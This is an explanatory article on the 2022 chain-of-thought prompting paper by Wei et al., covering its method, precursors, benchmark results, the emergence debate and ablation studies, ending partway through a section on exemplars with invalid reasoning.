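# Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models (Wei et al., 2022)

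## What chain-of-thought prompting is and where it came from

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting a large language model to solve problems that take several steps. The user puts a few solved examples before the question, each showing the working as well as the answer, and the model then tends to write out its own working before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), from the Brain team at Google Research, named the technique and measured its effect on performance in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. The researchers used existing models without further training and changed only the prompt.

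### The problem in early 2022

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. To generate text, it predicts one token, appends it, and predicts again from the longer text. Its size is its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts.

The older way to adapt a language model to a task is fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of that task. This changes the model's parameters, needs a sizeable set of examples, and usually produces a separate copy of the model for each task. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI popularised few-shot prompting as an alternative in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The user writes a handful of solved examples, or exemplars, into the prompt, followed by the new question. The model continues the pattern without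 any change to its parameters. When each exemplar contains only a question and its answer, the method is called standard prompting, which Wei and colleagues use as their baseline.

Standard prompting did well on simple question answering but badly on problems that take several steps, and larger models were not much better at these problems than small ones. Researchers call this pattern a flat scaling curve. One of the paper's baselines shows it on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems with 1,319 problems in its test set. Under standard prompting, the smallest version of Google's dialogue model LaMDA, with about 0.4 billion parameters, solved 2.6% of them. The largest, with 137 billion parameters, roughly three hundred times as many, solved 6.5%.

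### The method, worked through

In standard few-shot prompting, each exemplar is a pair, (input, output). Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the exemplars, making each one a triple, (input, chain of thought, output). The chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps in ordinary language that lead to the output.

The paper's opening figure shows the same question under both kinds of prompt. In the exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11. The model must then work out how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more. It wrongly answers 27, and no obvious slip explains the error (forgetting the lunch would give 29).

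In the chain-of-thought version, the exemplar's answer includes the steps before the final result. Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Given the same cafeteria question, the model now writes that there were 23 apples, that using 20 left 23 − 20 = 3, and that buying 6 more made 3 + 6 = 9. It correctly answers 9. The exemplar uses multiplication and addition, while the apple question needs subtraction and addition, so the model cannot have found the answer by copying the exemplar's sums. It follows the exemplar in writing down each quantity before using it.

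Under standard prompting, a model given exemplars *E* and a new question *x* produces the answer *y* from the distribution p(*y* | *E*, *x*). When the exemplars include chains of thought, the model first produces a chain of thought *c* from p(*c* | *E*, *x*) and then *y* from p(*y* | *E*, *x*, *c*). The answer can depend on *c* because a language model predicts each part of its output from the text before it, including text it has just written. Once it has written "23 − 20 = 3", for example, the "3" is part of the text from which it predicts the next line. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with school, where a teacher asks for the steps as well as the result.

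Wei et al. wrote eight exemplars by hand for the math benchmarks because most of the datasets had no training examples. A typical exemplar describes a grove that has 15 trees before workers plant more and 21 afterward, then gives the reasoning that they must have planted 21 − 15 = 6. Wei et al. used the same eight exemplars for four of the five math benchmarks. For the fifth, a multiple-choice benchmark called AQuA, they used four exemplars with solutions from its training set.

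Chains of thought do not have to contain arithmetic. In one exemplar, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The reasoning is that a pear is less dense than water and would therefore float, so the answer is no. In another, the task is to join the last letters of the words in "Lady Gaga", and the chain of thought identifies "y" and then "a" before combining them into "ya".

Wei and colleagues list four advantages of the method. Problems with more steps get more computation, since the model writes more tokens before answering. The written steps offer an "interpretable window" on how the model may have reached its answer, although they say that fully explaining the underlying computation remains an open question. The method could in principle apply to any task that people solve through language. A few exemplars in the prompt are enough to elicit it from a sufficiently large model.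 Higher benchmark scores support some of these claims much better than others.

### Neighbouring ideas

Wei et al. acknowledge that a chain of thought resembles a solution and can be read as one. They chose another name partly because solutions and explanations usually come after the answer. Other researchers have trained models to explain their predictions in words, often on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Those explanations come with the answer or after it, and are mainly meant to make the model easier to interpret. In an appendix, Wei et al. call interpretability "just a side effect" of their own method, which seems slightly at odds with their listing it among the method's four attractions.

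The order of reasoning and answer matters because the model writes from left to right. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had already warned against letting a model answer too early, because whatever it writes afterwards can only rationalise the answer and cannot make it more likely to be right.

Chain-of-thought prompting is related to prompting with instructions, but an instruction such as "answer the following question in French" adds to the model's input, whereas a chain of thought adds to its output. The two can overlap. Later in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues obtained step-by-step answers with an instruction and no exemplars, and *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) classes that technique as a variation of chain-of-thought prompting.

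Intermediate steps can also be written as equations or programs. An equation-only exemplar for the tennis ball problem would read 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* describes program prompts, in which the exemplar's solution is a Python program. The model writes a similar program for the new question, and a Python interpreter runs it to get the answer. So the model only has to set the problem up, whereas in chain-of-thought prompting it also does the arithmetic and sometimes gets it wrong.

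A model produces a chain of thought in one response to a single prompt. The similarly named "AI chains" of Tongshuang Wu and colleagues instead feed the output of one prompt into the next, and a person can inspect and steer the process between prompts.

### The research it grew from

The oldest part of the idea is training a model on written solutions. Wei and colleagues credit Wang Ling and colleagues with pioneering this in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). Most earlier systems for math word problems translated the question into a formal language, but Ling and colleagues trained a model from scratch to work through algebra problems in ordinary sentences. The 2022 paper later used their dataset, AQuA, as a test. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) likewise traces the inspiration for chains of thought to this work and its successor by Karl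 Cobbe and colleagues.

That successor, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), came from OpenAI and introduced GSM8K, whose training problems come with solutions written out by crowd workers. Cobbe and colleagues started with GPT-3, already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it on those solutions. They also trained a verifier, a model that judges whether a proposed solution is correct. The system could then generate many solutions to a problem and keep the one the verifier rated highest. According to OpenAI's summary, the system was nearly twice as accurate as fine-tuned GPT-3 without the verifier, and it scored 55% on a sample of problems where a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

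The 2022 paper's method needs far fewer written solutions than either of these approaches. Ling and Cobbe needed them in bulk, and good written solutions are much more expensive to collect than bare answers. The 2022 paper used eight exemplars, which take an afternoon to write. With those eight and no fine-tuning, Google's largest model, PaLM, scored higher on GSM8K than the OpenAI system. The same model could then answer questions about dates or coin flips with a different prompt.

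The work of Maxwell Nye and colleagues is a closer influence, and harder to separate from chain-of-thought prompting. Their *Show Your Work* appeared at the end of 2021, about two months before the first version of the chain-of-thought paper, and Maarten Bosma is an author of both. Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on what they called a scratchpad. To predict what a Python program would print, for example, the model first wrote down the state of the computation line by line, and this worked better than predicting the output directly. Scratchpads also let models add numbers of up to ten digits and evaluate polynomials. Wei and colleagues call this perhaps the closest work on program execution to their own, and say that they generalise from such special-purpose operations to natural language, which can express nearly any task.

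That fairly describes the difference in subject matter, but the difference in method is smaller. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that Nye and colleagues tried scratchpads with few-shot prompts as well as with fine-tuning. Exemplars containing intermediate steps were therefore already in the literature, at least for programs. The move to everyday language and the range of tasks were new in January 2022.

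### Who noticed it first

People outside universities and laboratories had found the effect even earlier. In the summer of 2020, one setting of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story in response to the player's text, ran on GPT-3. The writer Gwern's index of early examples, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, lists several anonymous items from that year on the message board 4chan. In one, players found GPT-3's "inner monologues" while talking to a character called Holo the Wise Wolf. Another is a screenshot of arithmetic done inside a scenario from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. Two posts by a user called kleptid are dated 17 July 2020. These look more like conversations with a fictional character than prompts built from worked exemplars, so they would be closer to asking for steps than to demonstrating them.

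The journalist Alex Reisner told the story in *The Atlantic* in April 2026, under the headline "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'". He wrote that the AI industry "is just copying a trick" that these players invented in 2020.

How much of his claim is right depends on which technique he means. The players did not invent writing out the steps before the answer, which goes back at least to Ling and colleagues in 2017. But they have a strong case for having invented the use of a prompt alone to get those steps from a general-purpose model, without further training. By February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell could write that prompts that make GPT-3 break math problems into steps had already been shown to be effective. Wei and colleagues cite that paper, but for a different point, that results vary with the choice of exemplars.

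"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" does not claim to be first. It presents the method as a combination of two existing ideas, written rationales and few-shot prompting, and the only records it claims are benchmark scores. It comes closest to claiming priority when it says that earlier work trained models to produce intermediate steps, while its own method uses prompting alone. This distinction holds for Ling and Cobbe but is weaker for Nye. It also fails for the players of 2020, who trained no models and are missing from the paper's survey of related work.

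The players mostly did not measure how reliably their prompts worked. Another AI Dungeon experiment from around that time shows why this matters. A player tried to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion. The player got the model to split the job in two, then ran one copy to return the first item of the list and a second copy to keep the running total. This worked after two retries where the model gave no usable answer, though it still failed on large additions. A reader who pasted the same opening question into the game got a muddled reply that ended by recommending a function called "recursive_sum()".

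An episode like this shows that prompting a model for steps can work, but not how often it works, how much the person's patience contributed, or whether a plain question would have done as well. One 2020 entry in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* does give a score in its title, 69% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. But the 2022 paper kept the exemplars fixed, tested them on models of many sizes, scored whole test sets, and compared each score with a baseline that differed only in lacking the steps. The players can be credited with the discovery without diminishing the paper's contribution in measuring it.

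### How the paper grew

The first version of the paper, from January 2022, reported results only for LaMDA, a model that nobody outside Google could run. Later versions added more results.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2022 | First version, with LaMDA only |
| 6 April 2022 | PaLM added |
| 1 June 2022 | GPT-3 added, with the math benchmarks SVAMP and AQuA, a robot-planning task called SayCan, and further ablations (experiments that remove or replace part of the method) |
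| 13 June 2022 | A corrected typo and a couple of citations |
| 10 October 2022 | Codex, OpenAI's model for code, and UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters |
| 10 January 2023 | A corrected typo |

The June revision probably added the most to the paper's credibility. It included results from GPT-3, which extended the evidence beyond Google's own models. GPT-3 was open to the public through OpenAI's interface, and Wei et al. published their full prompts, so anyone could now repeat part of the study. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine-learning conferences. By then, Brian Ichter and Fei Xia had joined the seven authors listed in April.

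The text also changed between versions. The April abstract defined a chain of thought as "short sentences that mimic the reasoning process a person might have", while the final abstract mentions only intermediate reasoning steps, without the comparison to a person. PaLM's reported score on GSM8K changed from 58.1% in the April abstract to 56.9% in the final tables, or 58.6% when an external calculator redoes the arithmetic. The acknowledgements thank Sid Maxwell for spotting a mistake in the original manuscript's manual error analysis, a correction missing from the paper's change log.

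## The measured gains and how they depend on model size

Wei and colleagues ran every test with both standard and chain-of-thought prompting. They used five model families. LaMDA ranged from 0.4 to 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 from 0.35 to 175 billion, while PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, and Codex, whose size the paper doesn't give, were single models.

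The models generated text by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so each prompt produced one answer. LaMDA's scores are averages over five random orderings of the exemplars. The order made little difference to those scores, so the paper uses only one ordering for the other models to save computing time.

### Arithmetic

The paper uses the same eight exemplars for every math benchmark except AQuA. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, first with standard prompting and then with chain-of-thought prompting. The last column shows the previous best results, all from systems with task-specific training.

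| Benchmark | UL2 20B | LaMDA 137B | GPT-3 175B | Codex | PaLM 540B | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.1 → 4.4 | 6.5 → 14.3 | 15.6 → 46.9 | 19.7 → 63.1 | 17.9 → 56.9 | 55 |
| SVAMP | 10.1 → 12.5 | 29.5 → 37.5 | 65.7 → 68.9 | 69.9 → 76.4 | 69.4 → 79.0 | 57.4 |
| ASDiv | 16.0 → 16.9 | 40.1 → 46.6 | 70.3 → 71.3 | 74.0 → 80.4 | 72.1 → 73.9 | 75.3 |
| AQuA | 20.5 → 23.6 | 25.5 → 20.6 | 24.8 → 35.8 | 29.5 → 45.3 | 25.2 → 35.8 | 37.9 |
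| MAWPS | 16.6 → 19.1 | 43.2 → 57.9 | 72.7 → 87.1 | 78.7 → 92.6 | 79.2 → 93.3 | 88.4 |

The GSM8K result made the paper famous. Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score by 39 percentage points to 56.9%, more than tripling it and passing the 55% scored by OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. On a test of 1,319 problems, a score near 57% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 39-point gain is too large to be luck, but the 1.9-point lead over GPT-3 could be.

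Codex did better still, at 63.1%, and beat the earlier record on all five benchmarks, although the abstract still leads with PaLM.

Not every record is due to chain-of-thought prompting. On SVAMP, PaLM had already beaten the previous best by 12 points with standard prompting. On ASDiv, chains of thought added only 1.8 points for PaLM and 1.0 for GPT-3. On AQuA, they lowered LaMDA's accuracy from 25.5% to 20.6%, though its score with standard prompting was only 5.5 points above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

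MAWPS, which has four subsets of different difficulty, shows most clearly where the gains come from. On the easiest subset, where each problem takes a single operation, the models already did well with standard prompting, and chain-of-thought prompting didn't help. PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. On the MultiArith subset, whose problems take several steps, PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3 from 33.8% to 91.7%.

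Wei and colleagues also had a Python program redo the arithmetic in the chains of thought. This barely changed PaLM's scores, but it raised UL2's from 12.5% to 28.3% on SVAMP and from 19.1% to 42.7% on MAWPS. So in a fair share of its failures, the smaller model had set up the problem correctly and then miscalculated.

### Commonsense questions, and which tasks gain

The next five benchmarks require everyday knowledge. CSQA is a multiple-choice test of general commonsense. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, like the one about the pear. The other three tasks are working out a date, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and turning a request into a list of robot actions (SayCan).

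| Benchmark | PaLM 540B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 78.1 → 79.9 | 79.5 → 73.5 |
| StrategyQA | 68.6 → 77.8 | 65.9 → 65.4 |
| Dates | 49.0 → 65.3 | 43.8 → 52.1 |
| Sports | 80.5 → 95.4 | 69.6 → 82.4 |
| SayCan | 80.8 → 91.7 | 81.7 → 87.5 |

PaLM scored higher on the sports task than an unaided sports enthusiast, who scored 84%. It also beat the earlier StrategyQA record of 69.4%, although the paper reports its score inconsistently, as 75.6% in the main text and 77.8% in the full results table. The SayCan test has only 120 examples, so PaLM's gain there amounts to 13 more instructions carried out correctly.

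On CSQA, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score by less than two points and lowered GPT-3's by six and Codex's by more than four. Wei and colleagues report PaLM's minimal gain in the main text but mention GPT-3's losses on CSQA and StrategyQA only in an appendix. They also suggest there that the method helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and performance with standard prompting improves little as models get larger.

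Later evidence further narrows the range of tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting helps. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with chains of thought and 56.1% without. Even that small difference overstates the method's advantage, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer and the comparisons did not adjust for this.

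Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models and found the same pattern. They mostly instructed the models to reason in steps rather than showing them worked examples. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were small or absent on most tests of commonsense and reading comprehension. StrategyQA was one of the few exceptions, with a significant gain in 10 of the 14 models.

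They divided the questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions across many subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Those with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain.

To find out why, they separated planning from execution. A model first wrote a plan for solving the problem, as a Python program for math or a set of logical formulas for logic. It then either gave the answer at once, worked through the plan step by step, or handed the plan to a program that could run it. Having a plan accounted for little of the gain on many of the datasets. Working through the plan helped much more, and the external program usually did best. Chains of thought therefore seem to help mainly by tracking intermediate results, which would explain why they help so little on questions like CSQA's, which involve no calculation.

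This is much narrower than the hope that the method would work for any task people solve through language, but it fits the 2022 numbers fairly well. The sports benchmark fits least well, since it involves no arithmetic yet gained 15 points with PaLM. But its chains of thought have a simple logical form, in which the player belongs to one sport and the event to another, so the sentence is implausible.

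### Problems longer than the exemplars

Wei and colleagues also made up two symbolic tasks, chosen because they are trivial for people and can be made any length. One is the last-letter task from the "Lady Gaga" exemplar. In the other, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the task is to determine whether it is still heads up.

The exemplars used two-word names. PaLM 540B was almost perfect on new two-word names, but Wei and colleagues play this down because the model only has to repeat the demonstrated steps with different letters. On the harder test, which used names longer than any in the prompt, PaLM scored 94.8% on three words and 63.0% on four, while standard prompting failed. Wei and colleagues concluded that chains of thought help a large enough model generalise to longer problems.

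PaLM's accuracy fell from 94.8% on three words to about 63% on four. If it made independent errors at a constant rate per word, its accuracy on four words would have been about 93%, so the drop is too large to come only from having one more word to get wrong. The paper doesn't test more than four words.

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended these tests to GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model. On coin flips, the model with the 2022 prompt made no mistakes on up to four flips and stayed above 90% accuracy until problems reached 31 steps. On last-letter problems with names of 1 to 20 words, chains of thought raised average accuracy from 10% to 51%, but the gain shrank as the names grew, until the method did no better than asking directly. The long answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number.

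Stechly and colleagues found the same decline in arithmetic expressions built from single-digit numbers. To check whether the decline came from small errors accumulating, they tested all 118 possible single steps in isolation. GPT-4-Turbo and four other models got every one right. The researchers infer that the model never learned the procedure from the examples. That inference may be premature, because a model can compute 7 − 5 correctly and still make mistakes when it has to find the innermost bracket of a long expression and copy out the rest.

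Their main experiment used Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of these problems with no examples and 59.3% with a chain-of-thought prompt written for exactly this kind of stacking. Accuracy fell steeply when the stacks were taller than those in the examples.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that such prompts work only when someone tailors them closely to the problem, but their scores are slightly more favorable to general prompts. GPT-4 still scored 51.3% with a more general prompt that gave a method for solving any Blocksworld problem, and Claude 3 Opus scored 37.1% with it, compared with 24.5% with the narrow prompt. The evidence about length is stronger than the evidence about generality. Wei and colleagues observed a real effect, but only for one or two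 extra steps, and these 2024 results show that it supported few conclusions about longer problems.

### Does the gain need a large model?

The paper's most influential claim is that chain-of-thought prompting does not help small models and yields gains only at around 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues call it an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines this as an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

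The GSM8K scores, arranged by size, support part of this claim.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Standard | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Every model under 10 billion parameters did worse with chain-of-thought prompting, including the four smaller ones that the table omits. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Some repeated themselves or rambled without giving an answer that could be scored.

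The results give less support to 100 billion parameters as the threshold for gains. Chains of thought tripled PaLM 62B's score on GSM8K, where it solved twice as many problems as LaMDA 137B, a model more than twice its size. Its score on MultiArith rose from 7.3% to 73.7%. Outside mathematics, even smaller models gained: PaLM 8B went from 55.1% to 75.2% on the sports benchmark, and UL2 from 34.2% to 51.4% on CSQA. PaLM 62B did lose slightly on SVAMP and AQuA, so the results at that size are mixed. A more cautious claim in an appendix, that chains of thought hurt most models smaller than 10 billion parameters, fits the results better.

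To see what larger models do better, Wei and colleagues read 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong answers. The model had misunderstood the question in 20 and left out a step in 18, and the errors in the other 7 included invented facts and repetition. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial portion of the errors in each group. For example, when asked how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, whereas PaLM 540B first converted the feet to inches and got 8.

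PaLM 62B missed 70.1% of the GSM8K problems, so PaLM 540B must have solved at least 38% of those to reach its score of 56.9%. Reading the wrong answers also showed that the improvement was spread across different kinds of error. This does not establish whether size was the cause, and Wei and colleagues note that larger models usually also get more computation in training.

Size and training are even harder to separate for GPT-3. The three smaller models came from one generation of OpenAI's instruction-following models, whose names end in "001", while the largest, text-davinci-002, came from the next. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, which the 2022 paper calls Codex. The models at either end of the steep last stretch of the GPT-3 curve therefore differ in training as well as size,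 and the paper's GPT-3 and Codex results are less independent than they look.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) tested more of these models on MultiArith, using the same eight exemplars. With chains of thought, the original GPT-3 scored 6.3% at 6.7 billion parameters and 44.3% at 175 billion. Comparing models within this series gives a much cleaner measure of the effect of size than comparing across series. Text-davinci-001 scored 36.8%, while the newer text-davinci-002 scored 93.0%, so changes in training mattered about as much as the increase in size.

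### Sudden or gradual

Even if small models lack the ability, it may not appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score models' answers.

Their argument starts from the observation that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the model grows. Suppose this error follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*, with constants *c* > 0 and *α* < 0. The probability of getting one token right is then

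p(*N*) = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*),

which also rises smoothly. But if an answer counts only when all *L* of its tokens are right, and the errors are roughly independent, accuracy is about p(*N*)^*L*. For an answer of five tokens, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − p), falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25 over the same range. The first measure makes the small model look incapable, while the second gives it credit for getting half the tokens right.

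*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability with model size depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The jumps disappeared when it counted wrong digits rather than wrong answers. With more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had marked as emergent appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures.

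GSM8K scoring is also all-or-nothing, although Schaeffer and colleagues did not rerun the chain-of-thought experiments. In a long solution, an error at any step can make the final answer wrong. If a problem takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will almost never solve it, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve about 60% of such problems. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore appear as a steep rise in the paper's results. UL2's improvement with a calculator suggests that at least one of the weaker models was closer to solving the problems than its score showed.

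The objection is weaker against the other half of the claim, because both prompts are scored the same way. Chain-of-thought prompting scored lower than direct answering on GSM8K below 10 billion parameters and overtook it somewhere above that size. This crossover matters to anyone deciding which prompt to use, even if it happens gradually. An answer with most of its digits correct is also little use to someone who wants the right total.

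Other researchers have objected more generally. According to Quanta Magazine, some scientists said the work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the abilities "evaporate" under other measures and objects that Schaeffer and colleagues used a very strict standard for counting a BIG-Bench result as emergent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the case for continuous measures but still identifies discontinuous changes in small models. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

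With training, a model can reason in steps with far fewer than the 100 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues reported as the threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of only 1.5 billion parameters that it had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its much larger model R1. The small model solved 83.9% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems far harder than those in GSM8K. This does not contradict the findings of Wei and colleagues, who gave small models only exemplars in a prompt and did not train them to write chains of thought.

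## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting changes several things at once, so higher scores alone do not show that the written reasoning produces the answer. The model writes equations and more tokens, and the exemplars contain many relevant facts. Any of these might account for the gain. Wei and colleagues tested each possibility with an ablation that keeps one of these changes and removes the rest. They ran most of the ablations on LaMDA 137B because queries to GPT-3 and PaLM were limited and expensive.

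### Three rival explanations

Writing only an equation before the answer did not improve LaMDA's performance on GSM8K. The model solved 5.4% of problems when the exemplars gave only an equation, compared with 6.5% under standard prompting and 14.3% with chains of thought. This comparison tests whether the sentences around the arithmetic matter, since a word problem is hard partly because the model has to turn it into arithmetic.

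Chain-of-thought prompting might help only because a longer response gives the model more computation, whatever the words are. To test this, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, with as many dots as there are characters in the equation that solves the problem. LaMDA 137B solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 6.5% under standard prompting and 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompting, which suggests that the extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement.

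The exemplars might instead simply help the model access relevant knowledge from training. To test this, Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in the exemplars to after the answer. The prompt contained the same text, but the model had to answer before writing any reasoning, and it scored 6.1%.

| What LaMDA 137B writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (standard) | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
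| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

(The paper's main results give 37.5 for the last SVAMP score.)

Replacing the reasoning with dots, or putting it after the answer, did no better than standard prompting on most of these benchmarks. The contrast with chain-of-thought prompting was sharper on the symbolic tasks. On two-word names in the last-letter task, LaMDA scored 77.5% with chains of thought, 7.2% with dots, and 0% with the reasoning after the answer.

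Prompting the model to write only an equation before the answer came within two points of full chains of thought on SVAMP and ASDiv, and on ASDiv the gap is about as large as the variation from reordering the exemplars. Most of these problems take one or two steps, so the model can get the equation almost directly from the question. The equation explains nearly all of the gain on these short problems. Wei and colleagues argue that GSM8K questions are too hard to translate into an equation in one step.

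Wei et al. give an example in which Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the second 20, and the model has to find his total. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6 and answered 6. With a chain of thought, it first calculated the points for the second period as 4 × 1.25 = 5, then gave the correct total of 9.

As Wei and colleagues say, LaMDA's equation is wrong because it takes a quarter of the 20 minutes instead of increasing the 4 points by a quarter. But 20 × 0.25 happens to be 5, so the equation still comes to 9, the right answer. LaMDA missed that answer only because it then added incorrectly. If a calculator had evaluated the equation, this attempt would have counted as a success. The example contains both a translation error and an arithmetic error, so we can't use it to separate the two.

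### How much the ablations exclude

The row of dots was fairly short because it matched the length of the equation. For the tennis ball problem, the equation 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 has 14 characters, counting spaces, while the chain of thought has two sentences and a sum. The dots therefore gave LaMDA less extra computation than a chain of thought would have.

A more serious problem is that LaMDA had no training in using dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a transformer with 34 million parameters and four layers on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of items, each a few digits long, and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. With 12 items, a model that wrote dots before answering got 100%, while one that answered immediately got 66%, close to chance, even after five times as many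 passes through its training data.

Dots can help because the model computes internally at every position, whatever the symbol. At one dot it can add up a pair of items, and in the next layer it can look for a third item that brings the sum to zero. At the final position, the model then checks whether there was a match at any of the dots. To confirm that the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze most of the trained network and gave its last layer access to only some of the dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available, reaching 98% with 60% of them.

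Learning to use the dots was hard. The model succeeded when half the training examples contained written reasoning that split the puzzle into independent sums, one per pair. When trained on dots alone, it was about 71% accurate on lists of 14 items, no better than when it answered immediately. Training on reasoning whose later steps depended on earlier ones failed in eight of nine runs. Ordinary written reasoning mostly has such dependent steps, and Pfau and colleagues judged that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from dots.

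Some larger models now do benefit from filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two Chinese open-weight models, using five exemplars that contained filler. On 2-fact addition, Kimi K2 rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens before the answer, and DeepSeek V3 rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots. Filler helped only between the question and the answer, not before the question, when the model had nothing yet to work on. The 2022 result therefore holds for LaMDA, and probably for its contemporaries, but extra tokens alone can improve accuracy in some models. They are still unlikely to explain a jump like PaLM's on GSM8K.

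The reasoning-after-answer ablation also rules out less than it seems to. It shows that reading relevant text in the exemplars does not help much, but it prevents the model from writing down relevant facts about the new question before it answers, which may be how recall helps. In the sports task, a chain of thought consists largely of recalled facts, such as that Joao Moutinho plays soccer and that being out at third belongs to baseball. LaMDA scored 85.8% when it wrote these facts before the answer and 63.0% when it wrote them after. The order clearly matters, but the benefit here could well come from recall. Wei and colleagues are right that the steps do more than activate knowledge on a task like joining letters, but the ablation doesn't show whether the same is true on sports.

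### Exemplars with bad reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting still works when the exemplars contain nonsensical steps, which one would not expect if the steps mattered. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the exemplars so that the reasoning no longer led to the answer. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The rewritten one subtracts 32 from 42 to find that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 10 to 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

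They tested the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems.

| Exemplars | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No reasoning (standard) | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| Valid steps in shuffled order | 23.1 |
| Reasoning about unrelated things | 11.0 |

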